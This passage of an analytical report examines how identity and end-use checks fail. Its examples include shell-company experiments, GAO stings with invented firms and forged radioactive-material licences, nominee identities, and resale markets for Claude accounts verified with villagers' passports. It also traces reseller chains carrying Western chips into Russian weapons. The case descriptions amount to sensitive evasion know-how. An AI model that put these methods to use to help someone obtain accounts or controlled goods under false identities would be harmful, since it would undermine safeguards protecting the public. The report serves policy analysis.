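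Some providers that offered a company by email might have asked for documents later. A journalist from the American radio network NPR went further than the email experiment and bought two companies in 2012. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* reports that the Belize provider followed the identification rule and the Delaware provider asked no questions. A bigger limitation is that the email experiment counts a request for a passport as success, even though a nominee's passport or a good forgery would satisfy it. The share of providers that would have identified a dishonest customer must therefore be lower than the share that asked.

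The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers to set up a company without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, while fully compliant replies fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two pools of providers differed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

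Banks did not do much better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. The banks barely distinguished high-risk companies from low-risk ones. The amount of money on offer made just as little difference, which counts against simple greed as the explanation. *Banking bad?* suggests that banks follow fixed routines regardless of who is asking.

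In a last variant, the researchers sent about 5,000 emails, half of them in the names of sanctioned Russian officials whom a list check should have caught, according to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023). In 2020 the sanctioned names had about as much success as harmless ones, and it took 14 enquiries on average to get an anonymous company. By mid-2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it took twice as many, though one person could still send 28 emails in an afternoon. The officials had been under sanctions since 2012, so the providers were probably checking more carefully. That is mildly encouraging for AI companies, which can also check more carefully without waiting for a new law.

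### Buying sensitive goods with an invented company

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has tested whether sellers of sensitive goods notice an invented customer. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes an operation that began in May 2008. Investigators invented a company with fake staff and a website, and rented American mailboxes for deliveries. They then approached manufacturers and distributors, posing as a customer for 12 kinds of sensitive item.

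The investigators bought ten of the twelve items. A distributor lent them the eleventh, a pair of encrypted military radios, and offered an investigator a job selling them. They did not buy the twelfth, an oscilloscope, because it cost over $7,500, but the distributor confirmed that they could have bought it without any verification. The table shows some of the purchases.

| Item | Price | The seller's safeguard | How it failed |
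|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered spark gap, a switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon | $735 | Form asking for name and end use | Accepted an invented name and company |
| Accelerometer suitable for "smart" bombs | $2,766 | End-user certificate | Accepted a false statement about research use |
| Gyro chip, which can steer missiles | $3,146 | End-user agreement; staff trained in export rules | Nobody checked a domestic buyer's answers |
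| Infra-red flags that identify friendly troops | $78 | Military ID | Seller never asked for it |
| Marine Corps armoured vest | $2,417 | Military ID | Accepted a fictitious one |
| Night-vision monocular | $3,600 | Sales only to military and police | Seller signed the company up as a dealer |
| Used F-16 engine computer | $570 | Driving licence and public-records search | Search raised no suspicion |

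Some of these sellers did try to check the buyer. The vest distributor noticed that the billing and shipping addresses differed and called the credit card company, which could confirm only that the card was valid. The seller of the engine computer searched public records and saw nothing wrong, but the man it searched for was invented and so had no history to find. The night-vision dealer's restriction no longer applied once it accepted the company as a reseller, and the company could then have bought the devices in quantity.

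The maker of another item, an inclinometer (a sensor that measures tilt), told GAO that the order had shown none of the Commerce Department's red flags. Kutz agreed, so following up on red flags would not have helped. GAO also mailed dummy versions of some items abroad, and they left the country uninspected.

These results don't give a detection rate, because GAO chose the sellers and American law did not require sellers to investigate a domestic buyer. GAO's tests involving radioactive material are more informative, because the buyer needs a licence and somebody has to check it.

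In 2007 undercover investigators invented a company and got it a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for five gauges containing radioactive material, without a face-to-face interview. When an NRC employee asked to speak to the company's boss, the investigator on the phone put the call on hold for two minutes and came back pretending to be the boss, according to PBS (2007). The investigators removed the limit from their copies of the licence and were able to order 45 gauges.

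By 2016 the regulators were doing better. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that they stopped two of three invented companies, each with leased but empty premises, from getting a licence. Exchange Monitor's *GAO Uncovers Lax NRC Security Measures* reports that in the third case an official accepted assurances that the company would build its facilities and hire staff after it had the licence.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the agency's next test, in which investigators bypassed the regulator and sent vendors licences they had forged from images found on the internet. Two vendors shipped radioactive material, which the investigators refused on delivery. A third order failed because the licence was recognised as a fake, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

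The NRC already had a database for verifying licences, but the stricter checks applied only to larger quantities. GAO recommended that vendors also confirm licences for smaller quantities with the regulator. Checking with the issuer exposes a forged document however good it looks. An AI company could similarly contact a business customer using details from an official register instead of those on the application, although this would not help if the official record were false.

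### Registers of owners

A beneficial ownership register is meant to solve this by requiring companies to tell the government who really owns or controls them. At the time of the first shell-company experiment, Findley and colleagues knew of only one such register, in Jersey. The UK and the EU have since promoted these registers widely.

The early registers did not verify what people entered. Findley and colleagues found a Mr Jesus Christ in the British register, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Those two are easy to spot, but a false entry with an ordinary name and an address in Leeds looks like an honest one. Britain has since started to verify the identities of directors and owners, which makes invented people harder to register, but a real person acting as a nominee can still pass. Checks also go out of date. Liang (2026) makes this point about one-off business checks in *Business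 identity checks face limits*, citing a sanctions-evasion case and new British prosecutions over directors' identities. For example, a shelf company can pass its check years before a dangerous owner buys it.

Other ownership registers are accurate enough but closed to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened member states' registers to everyone, and several countries then restricted access.

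In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, an interim rule exempted every company formed in the country, leaving the requirement only for foreign companies that register to do business there. The register therefore stopped covering Delaware and Wyoming companies, which had been among the easiest to buy anonymously. Even before the exemption, an AI company could not have searched the register, because Congress had reserved access mainly for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks.

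Findley and colleagues compared jurisdictions' laws on paper in 2010 with how providers there behaved in the first experiment. Providers complied more in places with stricter laws, and the researchers call the relationship relatively strong. But the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation, and the comparison can't show that stricter laws caused the better behaviour. The United States was the most important outlier among the major jurisdictions, with much worse practice than its laws would suggest.

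Registers are more useful for connecting companies than for finding their owners. Even false entries can repeat an address, a director or a service provider. Arnold notes that errors in the registration details of a tanker, the MT Koti, led UN investigators to networks they had not known about.

The Commerce Department has used the same weakness. In June 2024 it put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because so many shell companies involved in export violations had used them, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *The Ghost in the Shell* (2024). It added Turkish addresses in August. A new company at a listed address faces restrictions from its first day, whatever its name. This works better against disposable companies than listing them one at a time, and an AI company could easily do the same. The drawbacks are false positives, because one service provider may house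 many honest companies at the same address, and the chance that a network will learn of the listing and move.

### What AI changes in the forging of records

The May 2026 RUSI study is largely about whether AI will make sanctions evasion worse. Arnold distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which a model helps with a single task such as forging a document, from AI-enabled evasion, in which models run the scheme. Nearly all the evidence so far is of AI-assisted evasion.

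FinCEN reported that banks began suspecting deepfakes in fraud schemes more often in 2023, and that these schemes often involved fake or altered identity documents. North Korean IT workers have used AI to write CVs, build online personas and change their faces in live job interviews. These documented uses involve ordinary fraud and job applications. They don't show a weapons procurement network using AI to forge company records.

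The study's discussion of shell companies is mostly forecast. Arnold expects AI to invent names and addresses for large numbers of them, maintain their websites, file their paperwork and keep some dormant until a government sanctions the ones in use. AI might also design ownership chains across several countries to be as hard as possible to trace. Arnold says AI can already do some of this, which may be right, but the discussion of shell companies gives no example of a network using it this way. RUSI reports that FATF considered AI-enabled evasion in 2025 and found the topic "too nascent to draw conclusions", a position Arnold considers complacent.

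Better forgery probably matters less than it seems for obtaining a shell company. About one in ten approaches already produced an offer without any documents, and GAO fooled two vendors with licences copied from the internet. Forgery matters more when the seller looks at documents, as AI companies do when they ask for a passport scan.

The more serious possibility is that networks would make fewer mistakes. Arnold points out that people can manage only so much paperwork, and that investigators often catch networks through filing errors and details that several companies share. Software that gave every shell company its own plausible details would remove many of those links, but not all of them. Somebody still has to pay the registration fees and open the bank accounts, and an impostor's email address still has to differ from the real company's, as Rah Roshd's did.

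## Real people who lend their identities

Rah Roshd's suppliers could have exposed it by phoning the company it claimed to be. A call would not have worked if the order had named a nominee, someone who agrees to lend their name or identity. Lu Zhang, for example, was the nominee director of the New Zealand company that leased the arms plane. Some nominees know whom they are helping, while others think they are just earning a little easy money.

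A nominee lends an entirely genuine identity. The passport is real, and its owner holds it and has agreed to take part, usually for money. A stolen identity also belongs to a real person, but that person doesn't know that somebody else is using it. A forged identity depends on a document that no government issued, whether the name on it is real or invented. Fraudsters often combine theft and forgery into what Arnold calls a synthetic identity, for instance by attaching a made-up address to stolen personal data.

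An online identity check usually has two parts. The document check tests whether a government issued the document, and the face check tests whether the person at the camera is the one in the photograph. Someone using a stolen passport should fail the face check, and someone with a forged one should fail the document check. A nominee can pass both even when the software works correctly, because the document and the face are both real. Neither check establishes who will use the account afterwards, which is what the seller wanted to know.

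### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has tested employers' identity checks for years. Its IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, apply for remote programming jobs at Western companies under other people's names. An employer sees far more of a new recruit than an AI company sees of a new customer, because the employer interviews the applicant, checks documents, and then has staff who work with that person every day.

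Many of the identities are stolen. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman prosecuted by the US Justice Department, ran what investigators call a laptop farm at her house. American companies mailed work laptops there for employees they believed lived in the United States, and she kept the laptops running so that the workers could use them from abroad. She also handled some of their pay. The workers were on the payroll under the names of real Americans who knew nothing about it, some of whom ended up with false tax liabilities. The operation ended after FBI agents searched the house, and a court later sent Chapman to prison.

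KnowBe4, an American company that trains employees in computer security, reported in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers. The applicant used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and passed several video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 found out when its security software detected malware on the new employee's laptop.

In other cases, real people lent their identities. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American citizen in Maryland, got a job with a contractor that assigned him to software work for the Federal Aviation Administration. According to the Justice Department, the head of the company interviewed Vong by video and looked at his driving licence and passport, which were genuine and belonged to him. A person in the Chinese city of Shenyang, whom prosecutors linked to North Korea, then did the work. In late 2025, three more Americans pleaded guilty to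 lending their identities to overseas IT workers. Two of them had also taken employers' drug tests on the workers' behalf.

A careful employer could check the documents, see the right face and still employ the wrong person. But the scheme needed someone in the United States with an address and a bank account for as long as the job lasted. This was a weakness, because that person could go to prison and could tell investigators about the others. An AI company doesn't ship anything to its customers, so a nominee for an AI account may be needed for only a few minutes and can live in a country where American prosecutors have little reach.

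AI companies have also found these workers among their own customers. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Some seemed unable to write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude. OpenAI reported the same year that it had banned accounts connected with similar schemes, whose users had asked ChatGPT for CVs and answers to interview questions. If these reports are right, AI has reduced the training a North Korean worker needs to earn a foreign salary.

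They also suggest that an AI company can spot signs an employer can't. An employer sees one applicant's CV, while the AI company may see the same customer preparing CVs for several people, which is suspicious no matter whose passport is on file. But neither company's report shows how many such workers the company missed.

### What Claude's check asks for

Anthropic's revised privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, allows the company to demand identity documents in "certain circumstances" that it did not explain, according to VOI's *Claude Can Ask for Official Identity*. Anthropic's help page adds only that users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Most of what follows therefore applies to the users the company decides to ask, because a dangerous customer who is never asked does not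 need a nominee.

The user must have a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic refuses photocopies, scans, temporary paper documents and digital licences on phones. The user may also have to take a live selfie. The check usually takes less than five minutes, and a user whose photo is blurred can try again.

Persona, which runs the check, keeps the images. Anthropic says it can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own. Anthropic can still ban someone after verification, and the reasons it lists include opening the account from an unsupported location and repeatedly breaking its usage rules.

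The selfie is the main defence against stolen documents. SecurityLab's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026), an article from a Russian security news site, reports on Persona's published analysis of more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across all its client companies. In 86.2% of cases, somebody had presented a fake image or some other imitation to the camera. Of the attempts, 76.5% involved no AI-generated images.

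That last figure tempers Arnold's warnings about AI forgery, since most of the fraud that Persona caught was of an older kind. But AI-generated images may just be harder to catch, and the figure counts only failed attempts, so it can't show what share of fakes got through. It also doesn't cover nominees, who have no reason to present a fake image.

In September, Persona introduced a tool for re-examining suspicious checks after the user has passed. This might help with nominees, because some evidence appears only once someone else starts using the account. SecurityLab notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic uses the tool or how well Persona detects people standing in for others.

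### Villagers and verified accounts

In November 2026 a story spread that a Chinese trader was paying Indonesian villagers to verify Claude accounts, which were then to be resold. SecurityLab relays the story from the Indonesian outlet Tirto, which found the trader's post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The trader claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to complete the identity check in person.

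No independent evidence confirms that the trader completed any sales. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), a post on an Indonesian blog, makes the same point about the versions of the story that circulated on X, and adds that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed them. The trader may have made up some or all of the story to attract followers or customers.

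The blog also relays an older story that makes the method more believable. An Indonesian share-trading app once offered new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah, or about six dollars. People supposedly went to poor villages, signed the residents up, sold the shares and paid the residents in rice. This too is an anecdote from social media, but if it is true, a six-dollar bonus was enough to make recruiting nominees worthwhile, and a verified Claude account sells for much more.

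The evidence for a market in accounts is better than the evidence for the motorcycle trip. SecurityLab reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians, priced from 350 to 2,400 yuan depending on the subscription. The sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave the accounts open. In Russia, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) describes a trade in verifying accounts with the documents of people from other former Soviet states. It relies on the Telegram channel Baza, so it is weak evidence on its own. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026), in the newspaper Izvestia, also reports a Russian trade in which buyers overpay for accounts that may not work.

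These are asking prices, and nobody has published what buyers paid or how many accounts worked. None of the reports mentions a weapons programme or a hacking unit among the buyers. Most buyers are probably people who want help with programming and live where Anthropic doesn't sell.

### What a check costs each side

At about seven yuan to the dollar, the advertised prices run from $50 to $340. The price depends on the subscription, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The cheapest account is therefore the better guide to the price of an identity, and even its $50 has to cover a subscription, the nominee's payment and the seller's profit. So the check seems to add less than $50 per account if every account works. If half don't, a buyer has to pay about $100 for each one that does.

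Running the check costs much less. ZOLOZ's *Product Pricing*, an undated price list from another identity-checking company, gives $1.20 for checking a document and a face. Detecting AI-generated images adds $0.80, a search for known fraud patterns $0.30 and a blacklist $0.10, for a total of $2.40. Persona may charge Anthropic a different amount, but on these figures a seller can spend a couple of dollars and make an evader spend perhaps twenty times as much.

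The blacklist is more useful than its price suggests because it can record a person's selfie, ID number and device, which could let a seller recognise a nominee whose earlier account it had banned. The trader might then need a new villager for every account. People willing to do this are probably not scarce in poor regions, but recruiting them takes much more work than copying a file.

The buyer's total cost depends mostly on how fast the AI company closes the accounts. The totals in the table are the advertised prices multiplied by the number of accounts needed, assuming that buying in bulk doesn't change the price.

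| What the buyer needs | Accounts | At $50 each | At $340 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account that survives | 1 | $50 | $340 |
| A year's use, with a ban every month | 12 | $600 | $4,080 |
| A year's use, with a ban every week | 52 | $2,600 | $17,680 |
| A year's use, with a ban every day | 365 | $18,250 | $124,100 |
| A large distillation campaign | 24,000 | $1.2 million | $8.2 million |

The last row uses 24,000, the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies in February 2026, according to *Claude封号简史* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Those accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, or roughly 670 each. If every account had needed a $50 nominee, each exchange would have cost about 7 cents more. A large AI company could afford that, but the expense would be noticeable, and finding 24,000 willing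 people would take considerable work.

The cost of replacing banned accounts hardly matters to a state weapons programme that needs only a few. Buying a new $50 account every week for a year would have used about 0.3% of the $800,000 that the US Justice Department seized from one Iranian drone network. Replacing an account every day at the higher price would have used about 16%, though at that rate the interruptions would probably be a bigger problem than the expense.

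A lone offender has less money, but $50 is not much of an obstacle to someone planning a serious crime. GAO's investigators paid more than that for infra-red flags. Having to find a seller, trust a stranger who offers no guarantee, and leave a payment record may deter an amateur. Many lone offenders don't need a nominee, because someone with a valid passport, no criminal record and an address in a supported country can pass the check under their own name.

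### Arguments for and against checking identity

Judging by these prices, identity checks are mainly a defence against people who need a great many accounts. The checks also make bans more effective, because a banned user has to spend some money and time on another identity each time, rather than returning within minutes on a free account. This depends on the company noticing misuse quickly, so a check is much more useful to a company that also monitors what its customers do. Arnold similarly recommends that banks prepare their customer checks for deepfakes and also analyse customers' behaviour.

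Deterrence is another reason to check identities, and it probably works best on amateurs. A person who has photographed their own passport knows that the company can give their name to the police. That should discourage someone who is merely curious about a dangerous subject or temporarily angry. It won't discourage an attacker who expects to die or doesn't expect anyone to connect the crime with the conversation. No AI company has published a measurement of the effect.

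Investigators also get a name to start from, either the suspect's own or that of a nominee who may have met the buyer or a recruiter, or been paid by one. In the two best-known cases in this report, the American helpers led prosecutors into the North Korean schemes, but the conviction of Lu Zhang did not reveal who was behind the arms flight. A villager who took cash from a passing motorcyclist would probably be more like Zhang and have little to tell investigators.

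Identity checks also put privacy at risk. A company that asks for passports creates a store of documents and face images that thieves would want, alongside accounts that may hold very personal conversations. Keeping the images at Persona partly separates the two. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data and uses it only to confirm who people are, but according to the same help page, Persona can also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic will also hand data over when the law requires it. A dissident, or a patient with questions about an illness, could reasonably decide not to ask the model.

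Some honest people can't pass the identity check. The rules exclude anyone whose only identification is a temporary paper document or a licence on a phone. Those with only a paper document may include people who have just lost a passport or are waiting for a residence permit. Others pass and still lose their accounts, as the Russian passport holders say they did.

Huxiu's figures give some idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong people, although they cover all bans, not just those that follow an identity check. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. The reversals are 0.4% of all bans, which understates the error rate because most banned users never appealed. The rate is probably lower than one in nine, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. One user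 Huxiu describes had hidden a Chinese location for over a year, then lost the account because Anthropic's system concluded that the user was under 18.

The displacement argument is that checks move dangerous users elsewhere without stopping them. Some will go to a company with looser checks or download an open model. This matters less if the checked model is far better than the others for their purpose, because moving an attacker to a weaker model is then a real gain.

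Displacement also creates a market for verified accounts. Huxiu, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. Huxiu puts this at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and thinks users in China account for a considerable part of it. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who says six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Nearly all the demand presumably comes from people with harmless purposes whom Anthropic refuses because of where they live or who owns their employer. Their purchases keep the sellers in business, and a hacking unit can buy from the same sellers and look like another programmer in Shanghai.

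Identity checks would probably catch more dangerous users if companies used them only for the most dangerous capabilities and not to enforce regional bans. Fewer ordinary users would then need nominees, so the people still buying their services would be more suspicious as a group. Anthropic's page mentions checks for certain capabilities, but it also lists unsupported locations among the reasons for a ban. The company has reasons for its regional rules, including the fear of distillation, so it may be willing to accept a larger market in borrowed identities. That market also puts nominees at risk, because a foreign company has images of their faces and their passport numbers under accounts that strangers control.

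## Reseller chains for military electronics

A reseller chain is the series of distributors or agents between a product's maker and its end user. Each company in the chain can order under its own name, pay from its own bank account and sell the goods on, as resellers normally do. Unlike a nominee, who lies about who will use an account, these companies may not need to lie until the last sale or two. Russia still gets many of the Western electronics in its missiles and drones this way.

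### From the maker to the weapons plant

A transceiver is a chip that sends and receives signals. Shannon Thompson, a lawyer at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, told the US Senate that the same simple model can carry signals in a heating system or between a cruise missile and its wings (*Statement of Shannon Thompson*, 2024). Some chips that investigators have found in drones cost only a few cents, and Texas Instruments typically needs no licence to ship its products.

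Suppose the maker sells a batch of transceivers to an authorised distributor, a company with a contract to resell its products. The distributor sells some to a smaller distributor, which sells them to a trading company in Hong Kong. The trading company hires a freight forwarder to fly them to an importer in Moscow, and the importer supplies a weapons plant. The table shows what each company would normally know. Real chains vary, and some skip a step.

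| Company | Deals with | What it normally knows | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Authorised distributor | The distributor's identity and record, plus its sales reports if the contract requires them | That the reports name the real buyers |
| Authorised distributor | Smaller distributor | Name, address and stated use | Who buys next |
| Smaller distributor | Trading company | Name, payment and delivery address in Hong Kong | That the goods will stay there |
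| Trading company | Russian importer | That the goods are going to Russia | The importer's account of its customers, if it asks |
| Freight forwarder | Trading company and importer | Both addresses and the declared contents | That the declaration is true |
| Russian importer | Weapons plant | The end user | Nothing that matters here |

The companies at the far end of the chain know the most about the end user and have the least reason to refuse the sale. The manufacturer could face penalties at home but may know nobody in the chain beyond its distributor.

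Investigators call the middle of this route transshipment, which means sending goods to a company in a third country that forwards them to the forbidden destination. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, says American and European parts usually pass through "a chain of three or four intermediaries" (YAC News, *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone*, 2026).

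Customs records sometimes reveal one link in a reseller chain. KV's *Обход санкций*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes a study by NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption commission. The study covers NuanQin Technology, a Shenzhen company that says it makes smart toys for adults. Between January 2023 and February 2025, NuanQin sent at least 30 consignments, worth about $425,900 in total, to a Russian importer, Legion Komplekt. One consignment of 10,000 integrated circuits was worth $17,214, or about $1.72 per circuit.

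If a distributor had asked NuanQin what it wanted chips for, the answer would have been believable, because a maker of electronic toys needs thousands of cheap chips. The company's chip exports to Russia exposed it, but a distributor would have needed customs data to see them.

A chain can also start inside the United States. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Denis Postovoy, a Russian living in Sarasota, Florida, with procuring microelectronics and illegally exporting them to Russia, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025). The parts had both civil and military uses, including in drones. To a supplier, an order from someone in Florida looks like a domestic sale, and GAO had already used an invented company to show how little sellers check domestic sales.

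### Western parts in Russian weapons

Several groups take apart weapons that Russia has fired or lost and record the markings on the components. The best-known study is *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne for RUSI. The researchers examined 27 modern Russian systems and identified at least 450 kinds of foreign component, according to the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*, which adds that there was no suggestion that the makers were complicit.

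American companies had made 318 of the 450 components. Two of these companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western components, Euronews (2022) reports. Many of the parts were of a kind found in microwave ovens and were not subject to export controls, according to Reuters' *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022).

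By early 2024, Ukrainian officials had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American. By August 2026 the count was 5,816 parts in 202 weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. The totals grow as Ukraine inspects more wreckage, so they are weak evidence of whether Russia's supply is growing.

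Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an organisation that documents weapons in war zones and traces them back through their sellers, told the Senate in February 2024 that a rising share of the American chips it found dated from after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Those chips can't have come from stock bought before the invasion. Chipmakers often point out that Russia could buy most chips legally then and may still be using them up, and the RUSI team did find very old parts, including a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988 in a missile.

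A recent example is a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone that Ukraine shot down near Kyiv on 12 August 2026. Ukraine's military intelligence agency could read date codes on 12 of its parts, and seven were from 2026. YAC News reports that timing chips with markings consistent with CTS Corporation, an Illinois company, dated from as late as March. The newest chip therefore went from the factory, through resellers to Russia, and into a drone launched at Ukraine within six months. At least 98 of the drone's components were foreign, and 76 of those came from American companies.

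Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, also counts dozens of American and European components still in use in those missiles. Chuang (2026), in *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia*, reports that Ukraine found Japanese parts in about 90% of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia used in attacks, and that most of the parts were civilian and had come through third countries.

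The markings on recovered chips can be false. Scurry (2024), in *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*, told the Senate on behalf of the chipmaker AMD that many of the supposed AMD chips the company had seen were mismarked or counterfeit. AMD has an interest in that explanation, but Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the company was arranging to have recovered chips tested. Teardowns also can't measure how many chips Russia failed to get, because they only cover weapons that Russia managed to build.

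### Volumes and prices after the controls

The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, uses trade data to track Russia's imports of the 50 types of goods on the list that BIS and its allies drew up.

A January 2024 study of customs records for individual transactions found that Russia imported $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month before the sanctions. The monthly average fell to $565 million in the first six months after they were imposed, then returned to roughly its old level within another six. From January to October 2023 it was $932 million, only 10% below the pre-sanctions average. Imports of other components were down by 29%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *Challenges of export controls enforcement*.

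The institute's later figures look much better for the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the total value of these imports had long been down by more than half. Direct sales from the countries that imposed the controls had practically disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

The two estimates cover different years, so part of the gap may be a real decline. But they also use different records. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the newer estimate adds up what other countries report selling to it, which a country that fears sanctions has a reason to under-report. The institute's next edition is titled *Official Trade Data May Understate Russia’s Imports of War-Critical Goods* (2026), so the true fall may well be smaller than half.

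The data are also weakest where transshipment is most likely. Figures from the United Arab Emirates are missing and Hong Kong's are incomplete, so neither's share can be calculated reliably. Turkey, Hong Kong and the Emirates buy so many Western electronics for ordinary purposes that an increase can't be attributed to Russian demand. Hong Kong stands out in two categories, processors and other integrated circuits, where it took over the volumes that Western countries and their allies used to sell. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that these may still be mostly Western-designed or allied-made chips arriving by a longer route. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* supports this, reporting that Chinese companies, many of them obscure, shipped more than $1.5 billion of the most sensitive electronics from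 China to Russia under Western brands.

Much of the rest is substitution, meaning that Russia buys from producers in countries that have not imposed controls. The KSE Institute's *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026) puts substitution at about 67% of the imports, up from 55% in 2023.

Prices rose too, though by how much depends on the comparison. In 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300% on the listed goods, or four times what China's other customers paid. This figure makes the controls look most effective, but Russia already paid China a premium before the war. The premiums were smallest on integrated circuits and on the group of electronics that includes wireless equipment. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war, and the premium seems to have shrunk recently.

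Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* describes another study, which used data from 14 countries. The average price of controlled imports rose by 75% between 2021 and 2024, while the price of other imports did not change. For example, Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so each one cost about twice as much.

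A fall in value therefore understates the fall in volume if prices rose. The next table shows the two KSE estimates of value divided by the price rise in the 14-country study. The results are rough because the studies cover different goods and years, and an average price can also rise when buyers choose better goods.

| Change in the value of imports | Volume if prices stayed the same | Volume if prices rose 75% |
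|---|---|---|
| Down 10% | Down 10% | Down 49% |
| Down 50% | Down 50% | Down 71% |

However, the French economics institute CEPII (2025) found that trade with Russia in restricted products increased after February 2022, while trade in other products declined. It also found that imports spiked just before the invasion, which suggests that Russia stocked up.

### What four chipmakers checked

In September 2023 the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began asking AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments how their chips kept getting into Russian weapons. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), the resulting report by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, calls the industry's efforts "abjectly lacking".

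All four companies screened their customers. Texas Instruments processes more than 4 million orders a year and checks buyers when they open an account, when they order and just before shipment, according to Thompson. The company cancels thousands of orders each year. But the automated checks rely heavily on lists of restricted parties, so repeating them mainly helps when a government adds the buyer to one between order and delivery.

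Screening on the company's website was even weaker. According to the subcommittee's staff, online buyers ticked a box to confirm that the chips were not for military use and did not have to name an end user. When BIS asked about one online customer who appeared to be supplying Russia, the company could offer only the ticked box. This is hard to reconcile with Thompson's testimony that every customer must describe the intended use.

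The four companies mostly failed to ask who bought from their distributors. All of them told the subcommittee that their direct customers were not the main source of the leak. If that is right, the main source must be their customers' customers, and the way to find it is to inspect the distributors' sales. Texas Instruments and Intel did not routinely audit their distributors' export controls. AMD and Analog Devices did, but they did not audit every distributor every year, although an AMD official described such audits as "not difficult".

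In July 2023 an informant sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes supposedly bound for Russia, along with the types of part and the names of the intended recipients. The tip pointed to a customer of the company's largest distributor. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer, as did the distributor, but Texas Instruments never audited the distributor to check for other such customers.

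The companies were also slow to help outside investigators trace the chips. Texas Instruments received over 100 requests after August 2022 and gave no substantive response until February 2024. Intel took between one and 14 months to respond, and once answered a question about its distributors by pointing to the public list on its website. AMD took three or four months but supplied dates, distributors and intended end users where it had them.

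The strongest evidence that the companies could have done better comes from early 2024, when BIS gave each of them customs data and asked them to compare it with their own sales records. All four found risky buyers in their distribution chains. Similar data had already been commercially available, and a June 2023 KSE report was based on it. Several banks then asked KSE how they could use its data, but no chipmaker did. AMD later ran a special search in a commercial risk program and found another 11 suspicious companies.

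Analog Devices had gone further on its own by ending sales to brokers and through third-party websites, and by setting up a team to look for suspicious resale. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 financial year. The company did not say how many of the blocked buyers were harmless, so we can't calculate a detection rate from this figure.

The sharpest increases in the four companies' exports were also a poor guide to the main route. Their combined shipments to Kazakhstan were over 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, and those to Armenia nearly 12 times higher. Shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China fell over the same period. Yet investigators believe that most of Russia's chips come through those two places, where a diverted consignment disappears among billions of dollars of ordinary trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's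 customs-union partners, which include Kazakhstan and Armenia. (AMD objected to the combined figures: its products made up none of the total in 18 of the 27 entries.)

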